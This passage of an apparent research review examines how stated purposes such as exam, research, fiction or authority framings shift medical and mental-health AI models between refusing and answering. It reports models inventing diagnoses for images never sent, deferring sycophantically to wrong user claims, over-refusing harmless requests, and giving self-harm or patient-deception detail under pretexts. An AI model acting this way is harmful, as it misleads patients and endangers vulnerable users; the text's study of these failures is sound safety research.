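ChatGPT-4 leaned strongly towards diagnosing cancer, which the average does not show. It recognised 75% of melanomas, 48% of ordinary moles and 22% of benign keratoses (harmless growths). Its F1 for melanoma was 0.58, which implies that slightly more than half of its melanoma diagnoses were wrong. Relying on it would have frightened many patients needlessly and still missed a quarter of the melanomas.

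This study also shows that scoring can introduce errors. When the researchers had ChatGPT-4 extract the diagnosis from its own long answers, it agreed with the human annotators 92% of the time for answers from the website, but only 64% of the time for answers generated at a very random setting.

Newer models can fail just as completely on a particular disease. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested five open models on chest X-rays, including 432 with a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). Lingshu-7B found 67% of these cases and MedGemma 38%, but HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL found none. The last two wrote fluent explanations that named the signs of a pneumothorax and said without hedging that they were absent. If a framing got either model to rule out a pneumothorax, the attack would count as successful, but the answer would give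 no information about the image.

### Diagnoses with no image attached

Some models will diagnose an image they never received. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models about images in 20 subject areas without attaching any. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions that are common in evaluation prompts raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them.

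The invented medical findings were biased towards disease. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five image types, without supplying an image. Heart attacks, melanomas and carcinomas were among its most common answers.

Tests without images also cast doubt on accuracy scores. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy, on average. The team then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. If a framing raises a model's benchmark score, the model may therefore just be guessing from the questions more often.

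Details about the patient can turn a refusal into an invented diagnosis. *Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) sent 11,700 requests to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each stating that an image was attached when none was. When the request concerned a mole and gave no personal details, Claude declined all 100 times. When the user claimed to be a 65-year-old white man, it diagnosed melanoma 94 times. When the request mentioned a lesion instead of a mole, it again declined every time.

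GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every combination of age, sex, race and image type, while Gemini rarely did so. So although Huppertz and colleagues found lower refusal rates when they added clinical details, such details may prompt a model to answer without helping it interpret the image.

Vohra also found that parts of a response can contradict each other, so scoring only one part can mislead. The models had to fill in a form with separate fields for the diagnosis and the reasoning. In 62 of Claude's 94 melanoma answers, the reasoning acknowledged that the image was missing, but the diagnosis field still named a disease. A judge that read only the reasoning would have recorded these answers as refusals, even though hospital software that read only the diagnosis field would have received a diagnosis each time.

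A tester can easily check for this by also sending both the framed and unframed requests without the image. The correct response is to point out that the image is missing. If the framing also produces more diagnoses without the image, it is probably making the model more likely to guess.

### Fewer warnings on image answers

In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, researchers gave ten chatbots 25 text questions and five image cases about low back pain in November 2025. Disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of text answers and 28% of image answers. The researchers counted advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer.

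Experts judged 88.4% of 1,816 text recommendations accurate, but the chatbots' average diagnostic score was 1.70 on a scale from 1 to 4 in the three cases that tested image reading alone. The chatbots therefore gave fewer warnings when reading images, where they were less reliable.

The average again hides differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 included a disclaimer in every text answer but in none of its image answers, while DeepSeek included one in every text answer and four in five image answers. Gemini 3 Pro included disclaimers more often in image answers (60%) than in text answers (36%).

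The researchers suggest that images get past safety training because that training relies mostly on text. Their experiment doesn't test this, because the tasks differed in more than the image. The text questions imitated patients, whereas three of the image cases asked for a radiology report, which would not normally include a disclaimer. The researchers also chose the five cases to be difficult. A fairer comparison would ask the same patient question once with an image and once with a written description of that image.

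### Breaking a rule and causing harm

MedGemma's results show that a model can break the rules less often while giving more harmful advice. The authority framing lowered its attack success rate from 45% to 38% across the drug interaction and emergency questions combined, because the drop in interaction verdicts outweighed the rise in unsafe emergency advice. But many of the interaction verdicts counted as successful attacks were correct warnings, while the new emergency failures told patients that they could skip urgent care.

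A harm score can capture this difference. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated incorrect treatment steps on a World Health Organization scale with five levels: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Severe harm includes outcomes that require life-saving treatment or cause major permanent injury. The low back pain study used a simpler test, counting advice as a serious error if it was life-threatening or could cause permanent loss of function. On either measure, an infant overdose would rank far above a correct warning about two drugs.

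Refusals need a harm score too, because leaving out advice can injure someone. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), 29 physicians rated the benefit or harm of individual actions that an AI system might recommend or omit in clinical consultations. According to *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), that study found that recommendations carried a potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

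*IatroBench* (2026) scores the two kinds of harm separately. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for harm from advice it gave, compared with 0.48 for DeepSeek V3.2. But for harm from advice it withheld, GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 and DeepSeek 0.85. A test that counted only dangerous statements would rank GPT-5.2 as clearly safer and miss the harm caused by its caution.

The same applies when a framing overcomes a refusal. Under the exam framing, MedGemma named meningitis as the most likely cause of a high fever, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. This answer broke the rule against diagnosis, but it was reasonable and could save the user's life if it prompted a trip to hospital. To score its harm, a judge would have to record whether it told the user to seek urgent care, which the compliance label leaves out.

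## Why a stated purpose can change a model's answer

In Buskila's experiment, MedGemma complied nearly twice as often when a question had an exam framing, while orders alone had little effect outside diagnosis. Several explanations are possible. Safety training may conflict with a model's other training, or fail to cover some kinds of request. A stated purpose may be evidence about who is asking, or the model may go along with what users tell it. More than one of these explanations can be true, and some fit certain framings better than others.

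### Conflicts and gaps in training

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and some requests set safety against the other two goals. The second is mismatched generalisation. General training covers far more varied text than safety training does, so a model can understand some kinds of request that nobody taught it to refuse.

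Wei and colleagues designed attacks around both ideas and tried them on models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks got answers to more than 96% of the harmful requests, including all 32 from the developers' own safety tests. This is stronger evidence that the ideas help find weaknesses than that they identify the cause, because an attack can work for reasons its designer didn't have in mind. The researchers also found that one attack stopped working entirely when they reversed its instructions, so the extra text alone did not explain its success.

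Those models are long obsolete, but newer results support the idea of gaps in training. Gatys and Palaskar (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, made 15,401 pairs of matched harmful requests about images, with one request asking for an answer in words and the other asking the model to mark a point or draw a box. Averaged over five VLMs, the refusal rate was 31 to 59 percentage points lower for marks than for words, depending on the subject. Standing safety instructions did not eliminate the difference, but further training removed much of it. In two of the models, the refusal rate for marks rose by 64 to 85 points even on a subject left out of the training.

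A similar gap could explain MedGemma's response to the exam framing, though nobody has tested this inference. The medical training data that Google lists include many exam questions, presumably with answers, but no collection of refusals. A question presented as an exam item therefore resembles material that the model learned to answer every time. This would also explain why the framing did not produce unsafe emergency advice, because the correct exam answer to a question about a prolonged seizure is to call an ambulance, which doesn't count as compliance. The explanation fits the treatment questions less well. Medical exams ask about treatment too, yet the framing raised compliance on those questions much less.

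### A purpose as evidence about the request

A simpler explanation is that the stated purpose is relevant information. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user could be planning a holiday show, doing a school project or building a bomb, and the right response depends on which. In medicine, a student and a parent holding a medicine bottle might ask the same question about a dose. A model trained to weigh context should sometimes answer the student and refer the parent to a pharmacist, so a change in its response is not necessarily a malfunction.

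Bayes' rule shows how much a statement of purpose should count. Let $h$ mean that the user would act on the answer without consulting a clinician, and let $s$ be the statement. Then

$$\frac{P(h \mid s)}{P(\text{not } h \mid s)} = \frac{P(h)}{P(\text{not } h)} \times \frac{P(s \mid h)}{P(s \mid \text{not } h)}.$$

Suppose that 30% of people who ask about a dose would act on the answer alone. If 2% of that group and 20% of everyone else mention an exam, the last fraction is 0.1, and the chance that a user who mentions an exam would act on the answer alone is only about 4%. But the model can't check the claim. Once people learn that mentioning an exam gets an answer, the share of the first group who mention one may rise from 2% to 20%. The last fraction is then 1, and the chance returns to 30%.

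Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes a trade-off between rules and judgement. Clear rules make a model harder to manipulate but can work badly in unforeseen situations, while judgement can adapt but is less predictable. Anthropic generally prefers judgement, but thinks rules make most sense where errors would have severe consequences, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would encourage people to manipulate the model.

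Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that teaching a model either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent, can make it brittle when the intent is obscured. This adds to the account in *Jailbroken*, because even if safety training covered every form of request, a model that judged intent would still depend on what users chose to reveal.

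Models answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) sent Llama 2 13B Chat, a text model, 100 requests, most of them harmful but worded to look less so. It answered 39% of them. Adding statements that the user was antisocial mostly lowered this rate. Of four favourable descriptions (curious, altruistic, law-abiding and not seeking power), only "curious" raised it significantly. The researchers suspect that the model discounts users' praise of themselves. When they instead altered the model's internal representation of the user to make the user seem less selfish, the rate rose to 52%.

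It is less clear that MedGemma responds sensibly to stated purposes. Buskila's diagnosis questions described the symptoms as the user's own, even under the exam framing. People sitting an exam do not usually have the illness in the question, so this should have raised some doubt about the exam claim, but compliance still rose sharply.

### Deference to users and to text

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* with 4,995 multiple-choice questions about medical images. They asked each of 16 models the questions it had answered correctly again, this time under seven kinds of pressure, including a correction from an expert, an appeal to authority and an emotional plea. On average, the models changed 55.2% of their correct answers. The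 rate was 43.6% for commercial models, 53.3% for general open models and 70.5% for medical specialist models.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers built the test from questions on which pressure had already changed a model's answer. They also counted every change, whatever the new answer was. On a question with four options, a model that guessed at random each time would change 75% of its correct answers without any pressure. MedDR, one of the specialist models, averaged the same rate. The specialist models were less accurate than the commercial ones, so some of their apparent deference may have been guessing.

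Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2026), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating the Impact of Noisy User Prompts in Medical VLMs*, reached a different conclusion about medical training. Their benchmark, Med-CP, adds the user's diagnosis, and how sure the user is of it, to questions about medical images. On a 407-question version, a wrong diagnosis lowered MedGemma-4B's accuracy by 19 points, from 83.1% to 64.3%. Gemma 3 4B, the general model it is based on, lost 28.5 points. Comparing a model with its own base tests the effect of medical training better than comparing unrelated models, and here the training seems to have helped.

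Larger models were not reliably more resistant, roughly as Wei and colleagues predicted when they argued that scale alone would not fix these failures. Qwen2.5-VL lost about 30 points at both 7B and 32B. Xue and colleagues see no clear benefit from size in the other families either, although the 27B versions of Gemma 3 and MedGemma each lost about six points less than the 4B versions. Among the commercial models, GPT-4o lost 12 points and Gemini lost 31.

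Wrong diagnoses from the user lowered accuracy more when they were written in the style of a radiologist or teaching physician than in the style of a researcher or internist. GPT-4o had rewritten the messages to imitate each group, so the wording changed along with the implied expertise. Correct diagnoses from the user improved accuracy, so following the user isn't always a fault.

Some of this deference may have little to do with social pressure. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) gave models chest X-rays with clinical text and asked whether each case was normal or abnormal. When they replaced the text with that of a patient with the opposite finding, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%. When they swapped the X-ray and kept the text, accuracy was still 82%. GPT-5 also scored 83% from the text alone. If it had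 ignored the X-rays completely, the opposite text should have made those right answers wrong and left an accuracy of 17%, close to the 18% observed.

Nobody in that test claimed authority or asked the model to agree. Bhowal and colleagues similarly found that most of the effect of a false clinical note came from its content, regardless of who had supposedly written it. An authority framing may therefore work largely because it puts a confident medical statement into the text.

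All these studies measured changes in answers, not refusals. They are most relevant to the authority framing, which supplies an unsafe answer and asks the model to endorse it. The exam framing supplies no answer to agree with. This difference is consistent with the results for emergency advice, where only the authority framing led to more unsafe answers. A plausible explanation is that the exam framing leads the model to give an answer it would otherwise withhold, while the authority framing changes the answer itself.

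### What refusal looks like inside a model

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers can compare these lists for requests the model refuses and requests it answers. According to *Minionese* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends on a single direction in this space of numbers, and later researchers found families of such directions.

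Recognising harm and refusing appear to be separate. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied three text models with seven or eight billion parameters. They scored a request by comparing its internal state at the end of the user's text with the average states for harmful and harmless requests:

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmless}})\right].$$

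Here $h^l$ is the state at layer $l$, the two $\mu^l$ are the averages, and the cosine measures how closely two states point the same way. A positive score means the request looks more like the harmful ones. A second score, taken after the markers that follow the user's text, measures refusal in the same way.

To check that the first score reflects harmfulness, the researchers asked the models whether harmless requests could cause harm. Shifting the internal state towards the harmful average made the models start answering yes, but shifting it towards refusal generally did not. *HARC* (2026) reports a similar separation in five model families.

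Zhao and colleagues then applied the harmfulness score to harmful requests that the models had failed to refuse. The table shows the share that still scored as harmful.

| Model | Persuasive rewording | Attack template | Optimised suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 41.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.0% | 100% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 75.0% | 53.5% | 100% |

The suffixes, strings of text that a program had optimised to get an answer, suppressed the refusal but barely changed the sign of harm. Persuasion often worked differently, with between 25% and 58% of the successful persuasive requests registering as harmless. A good reason can apparently change how a model represents the request itself, at least in these small models.

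A model may also refuse a request without registering it as harmful. When the three models refused harmless requests, the same score still classified 79 to 100% of those requests as harmless. This could explain some refusals to read an ordinary X-ray, though nobody has measured it.

Medical models may also refuse for reasons other than safety. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) separates refusals that cite safety from those that cite inadequate visual evidence and those that give no clear reason. A refusal to diagnose because a scan is blurred belongs in the second group, and a user's claim to be a student doesn't make the scan any clearer.

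A framing might still weaken both kinds of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that different kinds of refusal have different internal directions. But shifting a model along any of these directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and over-refusing, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. If framings act on a shared control over whether a model refuses, a framing meant to overcome caution could also remove a justified statement that the image is unreadable. This is an inference, but it would fit Vohra's finding that personal details could turn Claude's refusals into diagnoses of images it had never received.

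### How an image affects refusals learned from text

Early evidence suggested that adding vision weakens refusals. *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2024) tracked Llama 2 Chat 7B as it was trained to handle images. The model became less likely to refuse even though the training data were safe, and its attack success rate on safety tests with images reached 96.2%. It kept most of its other language abilities.

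Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, looked for the cause inside LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 by comparing requests containing an image with the same requests containing a caption instead. A simple classifier could tell safe from unsafe requests by the model's internal state about 90% of the time for captions, but only about 65% for images. A classifier trained on the caption versions labelled roughly 70% of the unsafe image requests as safe. The further an image shifted the model's internal state towards the safe side, the more likely the model was to comply.

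Newer models are less consistent. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLMs in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, and five refused more than 90% of openly harmful requests whatever image came with the text. Adding a harmful image lowered refusals from 90.7% to 76.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but raised them from 85.6% to 95.6% for Qwen3-VL-2B.

In all ten models, refusal depended mainly on words. When the accompanying question was neutral, the models refused 10 to 93% of the time if the image showed something harmful and 62 to 100% if it contained harmful text. Li and colleagues could capture the models' internal response to harmful text with about five directions, but needed at least 50 for harmful images. This suggests that the models have no compact equivalent of text refusal for images.

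A blank image can also make a model more cautious. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank picture to 100 harmless requests that sounded as if they involved deception or harassment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of the requests without the picture and 63% with it. Refusals rose from 12% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini and from 11% to 34% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On neutral requests, refusal rates for three of the four models changed by at most two percentage points.

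Zhang and colleagues point out that users may attach images more often in sensitive situations, in which case some extra caution could be reasonable. But the effect also varied with the colour and size of the blank picture, which have no bearing on risk. Telling the three affected models to disregard the picture removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase. Some open models showed no increase, and others showed a decrease.

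The general claim that images weaken refusals is therefore out of date. None of these experiments used ordinary clinical requests, so a medical scan could have a different effect again. Buskila's text-only results for MedGemma can't be assumed to hold for questions about scans. A tester who adds an image to only one of two conditions could easily mistake the image's effect for the framing's.

### Why a reason may work where an order fails

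Ghandeharioun and colleagues provide the closest direct comparison. Telling Llama 2 to fulfil requests had almost no effect on its response rate, although telling it to refuse worked. Trying to directly change its willingness to answer raised the response rate by at most 7.7%, while changing its internal representation of the user had a much larger effect. The study used mostly harmful requests and one older text model, but the pattern resembles Buskila's results, in which a new context had more effect than insistence.

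The rest of the explanation is inference. A plausible purpose changes the situation the model is responding to, and may make an answer appropriate. A bare order to ignore ethics doesn't change the situation, and it openly conflicts with the developer's rules. OpenAI, for one, instructs its models not to follow such orders. The exam framing doesn't require the model to break a rule, so it wouldn't trigger that kind of training.

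An order to ignore ethics could count against the user. A radiology student who wants help with a practice film has little reason to mention ethics, while someone who expects a refusal does. This would make the order more common among risky users than among others, so a model that applied Bayes' rule correctly would become more cautious. None of the medical imaging studies has tested this.

The competing-objectives explanation suggests the opposite. Every order puts some pressure on a model to follow instructions, and a little may be enough where its refusals are weak. That could explain why both of Buskila's override instructions appeared to raise compliance on diagnosis, though simply repeating the question raised it about as much. The instructions that worked for Wei and colleagues in 2023 controlled the form of the answer rather than simply telling the model to ignore its rules, so their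 success is weak evidence about the effect of bare orders.

Because MedGemma is open, researchers could test this explanation directly by applying the two scores from Zhao and colleagues to Buskila's questions. If a purpose works as evidence, the exam framing should lower the harmfulness score, and an override instruction should not. If the exam framing lowers only the refusal score, the model's assessment of the risk hasn't changed and it is answering anyway. The researchers would first have to check that MedGemma's caution about diagnosis affects the harmfulness score at all, since Zhao and colleagues built that score from requests for help with serious wrongdoing.

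## The same framings in mental health, medicines and law

Most of the information MedGemma gave under the exam framing, such as a likely diagnosis or a usual dose, is in textbooks and has many harmless uses. A detailed answer about suicide or self-harm can kill the person who asked for it, so a stated purpose should count for less on those subjects. In 2025, models often still gave such answers when users stated a purpose. By 2026, most withheld them despite a stated purpose, but many were still easy to persuade on related subjects.

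### Suicide and self-harm

In 2025, chatbots sometimes answered dangerous questions that were asked without any framing. In a study published that August in *Psychiatric Services*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude generally avoided the highest-risk questions about suicide but were inconsistent on less extreme ones, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2025). ChatGPT was the most likely to answer high-risk questions directly, and Claude was the most likely to answer medium- and low-risk ones, according to Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide*.

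Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca tested purpose framings on five chatbots: Pi and one each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity. Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI’s handling of suicide-related questions* (2025) reports that four gave detailed advice when the request seemed hypothetical or academic, and only Pi kept refusing. The models repeatedly responded favorably to the academic purpose, even though the researchers also stated a wish to self-harm in the conversations. Canca pointed out that some of the detail would have been unnecessary even for research, so the models could have detected that the request didn't fit its stated purpose.

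The published accounts show that these safeguards could fail when a request came with a stated purpose. They give no success rates and describe no control in which the researchers simply repeated the request, so it is unclear how often the safeguards failed or how much the stated purpose contributed.

Northeastern University reported that the researchers received only automated acknowledgements from the companies. A Los Angeles Times article republished by The Star, *AIs gave scarily specific self-harm advice to users expressing suicidal intent* (2025), reported that the developers had changed their models so that the same prompts no longer worked. Both could be true, since a company can fix a problem without replying to the person who reported it. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was working with mental health experts to improve ChatGPT's responses to vulnerable users.

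Testers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and found a similar weakness in ChatGPT. It usually warned them about the risks but still gave harmful advice when they said it was for a presentation or school project, Fortune reported.

Schoene and Canca later tested eight chatbots on 16 subjects, including suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, substance use and bipolar disorder. Most models now kept refusing repeated requests for advice on suicide and self-harm, but their refusals were easy to overcome on most other subjects, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*. The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had a failure rate of 81%. Claude refused most often, and Grok did as well as Claude's Sonnet model. The companies did not respond to the researchers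 or the university's news service.

Three unrelated models are unlikely to fail in exactly the same share of conversations. The 81% rate may instead be the share of subjects on which each model failed at least once, which would be 13 of 16. Each model would then have had no failures on the other three subjects, perhaps including suicide and self-harm. A model could also have refused most individual requests and still have a failure rate of 81%.

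The researchers stated a harmful intention openly in some conversations and concealed it in others, for example by posing as a novelist. Concealment made failures more likely, but the university's article doesn't give separate rates. Canca also noted that some models were more guarded about gambling or insomnia than about eating disorders or bipolar disorder, which are more dangerous. This is more consistent with gaps in safety training than with models weighing a purpose against the possible harm. Developers worked hard on safeguards for suicide, but these didn't extend far to other topics.

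Creative writing remains a weak point even on suicide. The non-profit research group Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that current models are much less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but that most were still too willing to help with suicide-related fiction and similar writing tasks when the user's distress should have been apparent. Models increasingly recommended support and supplied the harmful material in the same response. A test that looked only for a helpline number would count such a response as safe.

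OpenAI told Axios the results showed encouraging progress, Google said Gemini was continuing to improve, and Anthropic cited its training and its software for detecting signs of crisis.

### Hiding risks from a patient

In mental health tests, the person at risk is usually the user. Sblendorio, Dentamaro and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-Based and Locally Deployed Language Models in Nursing and Health Care*, also tested requests that could harm someone else. They gave 17 models available in March 2025 four requests for help with unethical conduct towards patients. One was explicit, the next used a fictional framing and concerned a doctor who hides the risks of surgery from a patient, and the other two were more elaborate. Five experts graded the answers without knowing which model had written them.

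| Request | Refused | Partly gave way | Gave harmful detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 13 | 0 | 4 |
| Fictional framing | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| More elaborate | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Most elaborate | 5 | 6 | 6 |

DeepSeek-R1, Perplexity Sonar, Mistral Large 2 and a small Qwen model failed to refuse even the explicit request, so there was little refusal behavior for the fictional framing to bypass. Of the 13 models that refused the explicit request, six gave harmful detail under the fictional framing and three partly complied. The four that still refused were Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, Microsoft Copilot and Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a small medical model. Only the two Claude models refused all four requests.

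More elaborate requests were not consistently harder for the models to refuse. Copilot refused the fictional request but gave harmful detail on both of the more elaborate ones, while OpenAI's o1-preview failed the fictional request and refused the most elaborate. The subject changed along with the framing, and the study gives only one grade per model for each request, so the drop from 13 refusals to four can't be attributed to the fictional framing alone.

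The refusals also differed in style. OpenAI's models tended to apologise politely, while Anthropic's models and Google's Gemma 2 told the user directly what was unethical about the request. Sblendorio and colleagues gave their top grade only to refusals that named the ethical violation and proposed an acceptable alternative.

How firmly a model refused the explicit request didn't predict whether it would resist the fictional framing. Gemma 2, Gemini 2.0 Pro and Grok 2 all earned the top grade on the explicit request and the bottom grade on the fictional one. Bio-Medical-Llama earned only the second-best grade on the explicit request, but it refused the fictional one too. The researchers credit its medical training, but they did not test the general model it was built from. Bio-Medical-Llama also gave unsafe advice elsewhere, suggesting newspaper for the disposal of used needles.

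### Medicines and legal advice

Buskila's MedGemma experiment is still the best controlled evidence on medicines, but its questions about doses and drug combinations resembled those of ordinary patients. They don't show what happens when someone wants a prescription medicine for misuse and claims to be studying pharmacology.

The second Northeastern study is more relevant because it included substance use, and chatbots gave advice even when the fictional user was a minor. But Northeastern University gives no failure rate for that subject and doesn't compare responses with and without a stated purpose. The study therefore supports a general concern about drug advice more than any claim about framing.

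Evidence on law is thinner still. The fictional request in the nursing study was for a legal strategy to defend the doctor, and nine of the 17 models gave answers that the experts graded as harmful. This is the only measurement on legal advice in these studies, and it is hard to interpret because a single grade doesn't distinguish defending a doctor accused of misconduct, which is ordinary legal work, from helping a doctor plan to deceive a patient. It is also weak evidence about routine legal questions, such as whether a tenant can break a lease, where the main danger is wrong advice.

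The large effects in these small studies may not be typical, since Nayan and colleagues found almost no average effect from academic or hypothetical framings across 35 open models.

### Deaths in which a stated purpose may have played a part

The clearest real case comes from an inquest in England into the death of a 16-year-old boy in May 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about suicide methods the night before he died. The coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, had read the exchange and said ChatGPT showed some concern about why the boy was asking but didn't end the conversation. Wilkinson said this concern was "sidestepped" when the boy said he was asking for research purposes (The Guardian, 2026).

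Newsbomb's *Βρετανία*, a Greek report on the inquest, adds that a police officer gave similar evidence. The inquest also heard that a culture of bullying at the boy's former school had contributed significantly to his mental health problems. OpenAI replied that it had continued to improve ChatGPT's training to recognise distress, calm conversations and direct people to support.

This evidence is stronger than an allegation in a lawsuit, because a coroner and a police officer described a record that investigators had recovered. It supports the claim that the user stated a research purpose before ChatGPT gave a harmful answer. The reports describe no finding that the answer caused the death, or that ChatGPT would have refused without the stated purpose.

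In the United States, the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son detailed suicide instructions and encouraged him. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI called the death a tragedy in its court filing but denied causing it, and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also argued that he had misused the product and broken its terms, which prohibit seeking advice on self-harm. In *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, Thubron quotes the family's lawyer, who replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to work.

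Neither of those reports describes a fictional or research purpose, nor does PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny*, which focuses on the boy's growing attachment to the chatbot. But OpenAI's defence would matter whenever a user had disguised the reason for a request. Responsibility shifts towards the user if a false purpose counts as misuse, but back towards the company if developers can foresee that distressed people will hide their reasons.

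Other lawsuits allege harm in conversations in which no pretext was reported. *Will I be OK?* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that the parents of a 19-year-old allege ChatGPT recommended a fatal combination of drugs to their son, who trusted it to help him experiment safely. A Canadian mother alleges that ChatGPT supported her daughter's suicidal thoughts and doubts about crisis helplines. Her lawyers counted 18 similar suits in a coordinated California proceeding, according to Hindustan Times' *'Maybe this is the end': Mother alleges ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*. OpenAI says it trains its models to guide people with thoughts of self-harm towards professional help. If these allegations are accurate, defending against purpose framings would address only part of the problem.

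### Ordinary use, severity and signs of distress

Three features help explain why the same stated purpose deserves different weight in different domains.

| Request | Ordinary educational use | Possible harm | Earlier signs of distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a scan or naming a diagnosis | Common | Wrong or delayed treatment | Usually less relevant |
| Doses and drug combinations | Common | Poisoning, sometimes fatal | Important if the user may intend an overdose |
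| Methods of suicide or self-harm | Narrow, since most teaching doesn't need them | Injury or death | Often present, sometimes only implied |
| Weight loss and restrictive eating | Common for general advice | Serious illness, sometimes fatal | Often only implied |
| Hiding risks from a patient, or defending someone who did | Ethics teaching and legal work | Injury to someone else | Little help, because the patient is not in the conversation |

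A simple rule combines these features. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer will lead to harm, $H$ the size of that harm, and $B$ the benefit if the user has an ordinary purpose. On balance, answering does more good than harm if

$$(1-p)B > pH, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{p}{1-p} < \frac{B}{H}.$$

Ordinary educational use raises $B$, severity raises $H$, and distress raises $p$. A stated purpose can lower $p$, but even a small remaining risk may be too much when the possible harm is death and a student would gain little from the detail.

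Suppose that 5% of people who ask a certain question would use the answer to hurt themselves, and that the others are ten times as likely to mention research. The risk for someone who mentions research is then about 0.5%. If that person also shows signs of distress, and such signs are 50 times as common among people at risk, the risk rises to 21%. If people at risk have learned to mention research as often as everyone else, mentioning it no longer lowers the risk, and the same person's risk is 72%.

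This reasoning helps only if the model detects the distress, and many models don't when the signs are scattered. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, worked with three mental health support workers on nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. A scripted user asked for everyday help and gave five signs of trouble, either all in the 21st message or spread across the conversation up to that point. The support workers set a standard for each response, from suggesting support to pausing the everyday task.

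GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met the standard in 26 to 59% of conversations when the signs came together, but in only 3 to 6% when they were spread out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 met it in 68 to 97% and 59 to 87%. Peart and colleagues did not test false purposes, but a model that has missed the signs has no basis for rejecting a false purpose.

Indirect signs of risk cause similar trouble. The company Mpathic tested six models in conversations designed by clinicians, and the models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). The tests also included disordered eating presented as dieting, discipline or fitness. Users who present it this way may be sincere, because people with eating disorders often see restricting food as a goal rather than a symptom.

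Refusing every question about diet would therefore fail many ordinary users, as Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safer for Whom?*. They put 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum to three open models, with and without a short biography of the user. An answer gets full marks for safety if it is low-risk on seven kinds of harm. Biographies that openly indicated an eating disorder raised the safety score by 10 to 14 percentage points.

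Truthful information about the user can thus make answers safer, just as a false purpose can make them more dangerous. But safety also varied with the user's stated race, gender and especially body size. Wang and colleagues link this pattern to the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin white women.

None of these studies measured how a stated purpose and signs of distress interact. A direct test would put the same framed request at the end of two otherwise identical conversations, one with signs of distress and one without, then repeat both without the framing. If a model responds appropriately to both the stated purpose and the distress, the framing should have much less effect when there are signs of distress.

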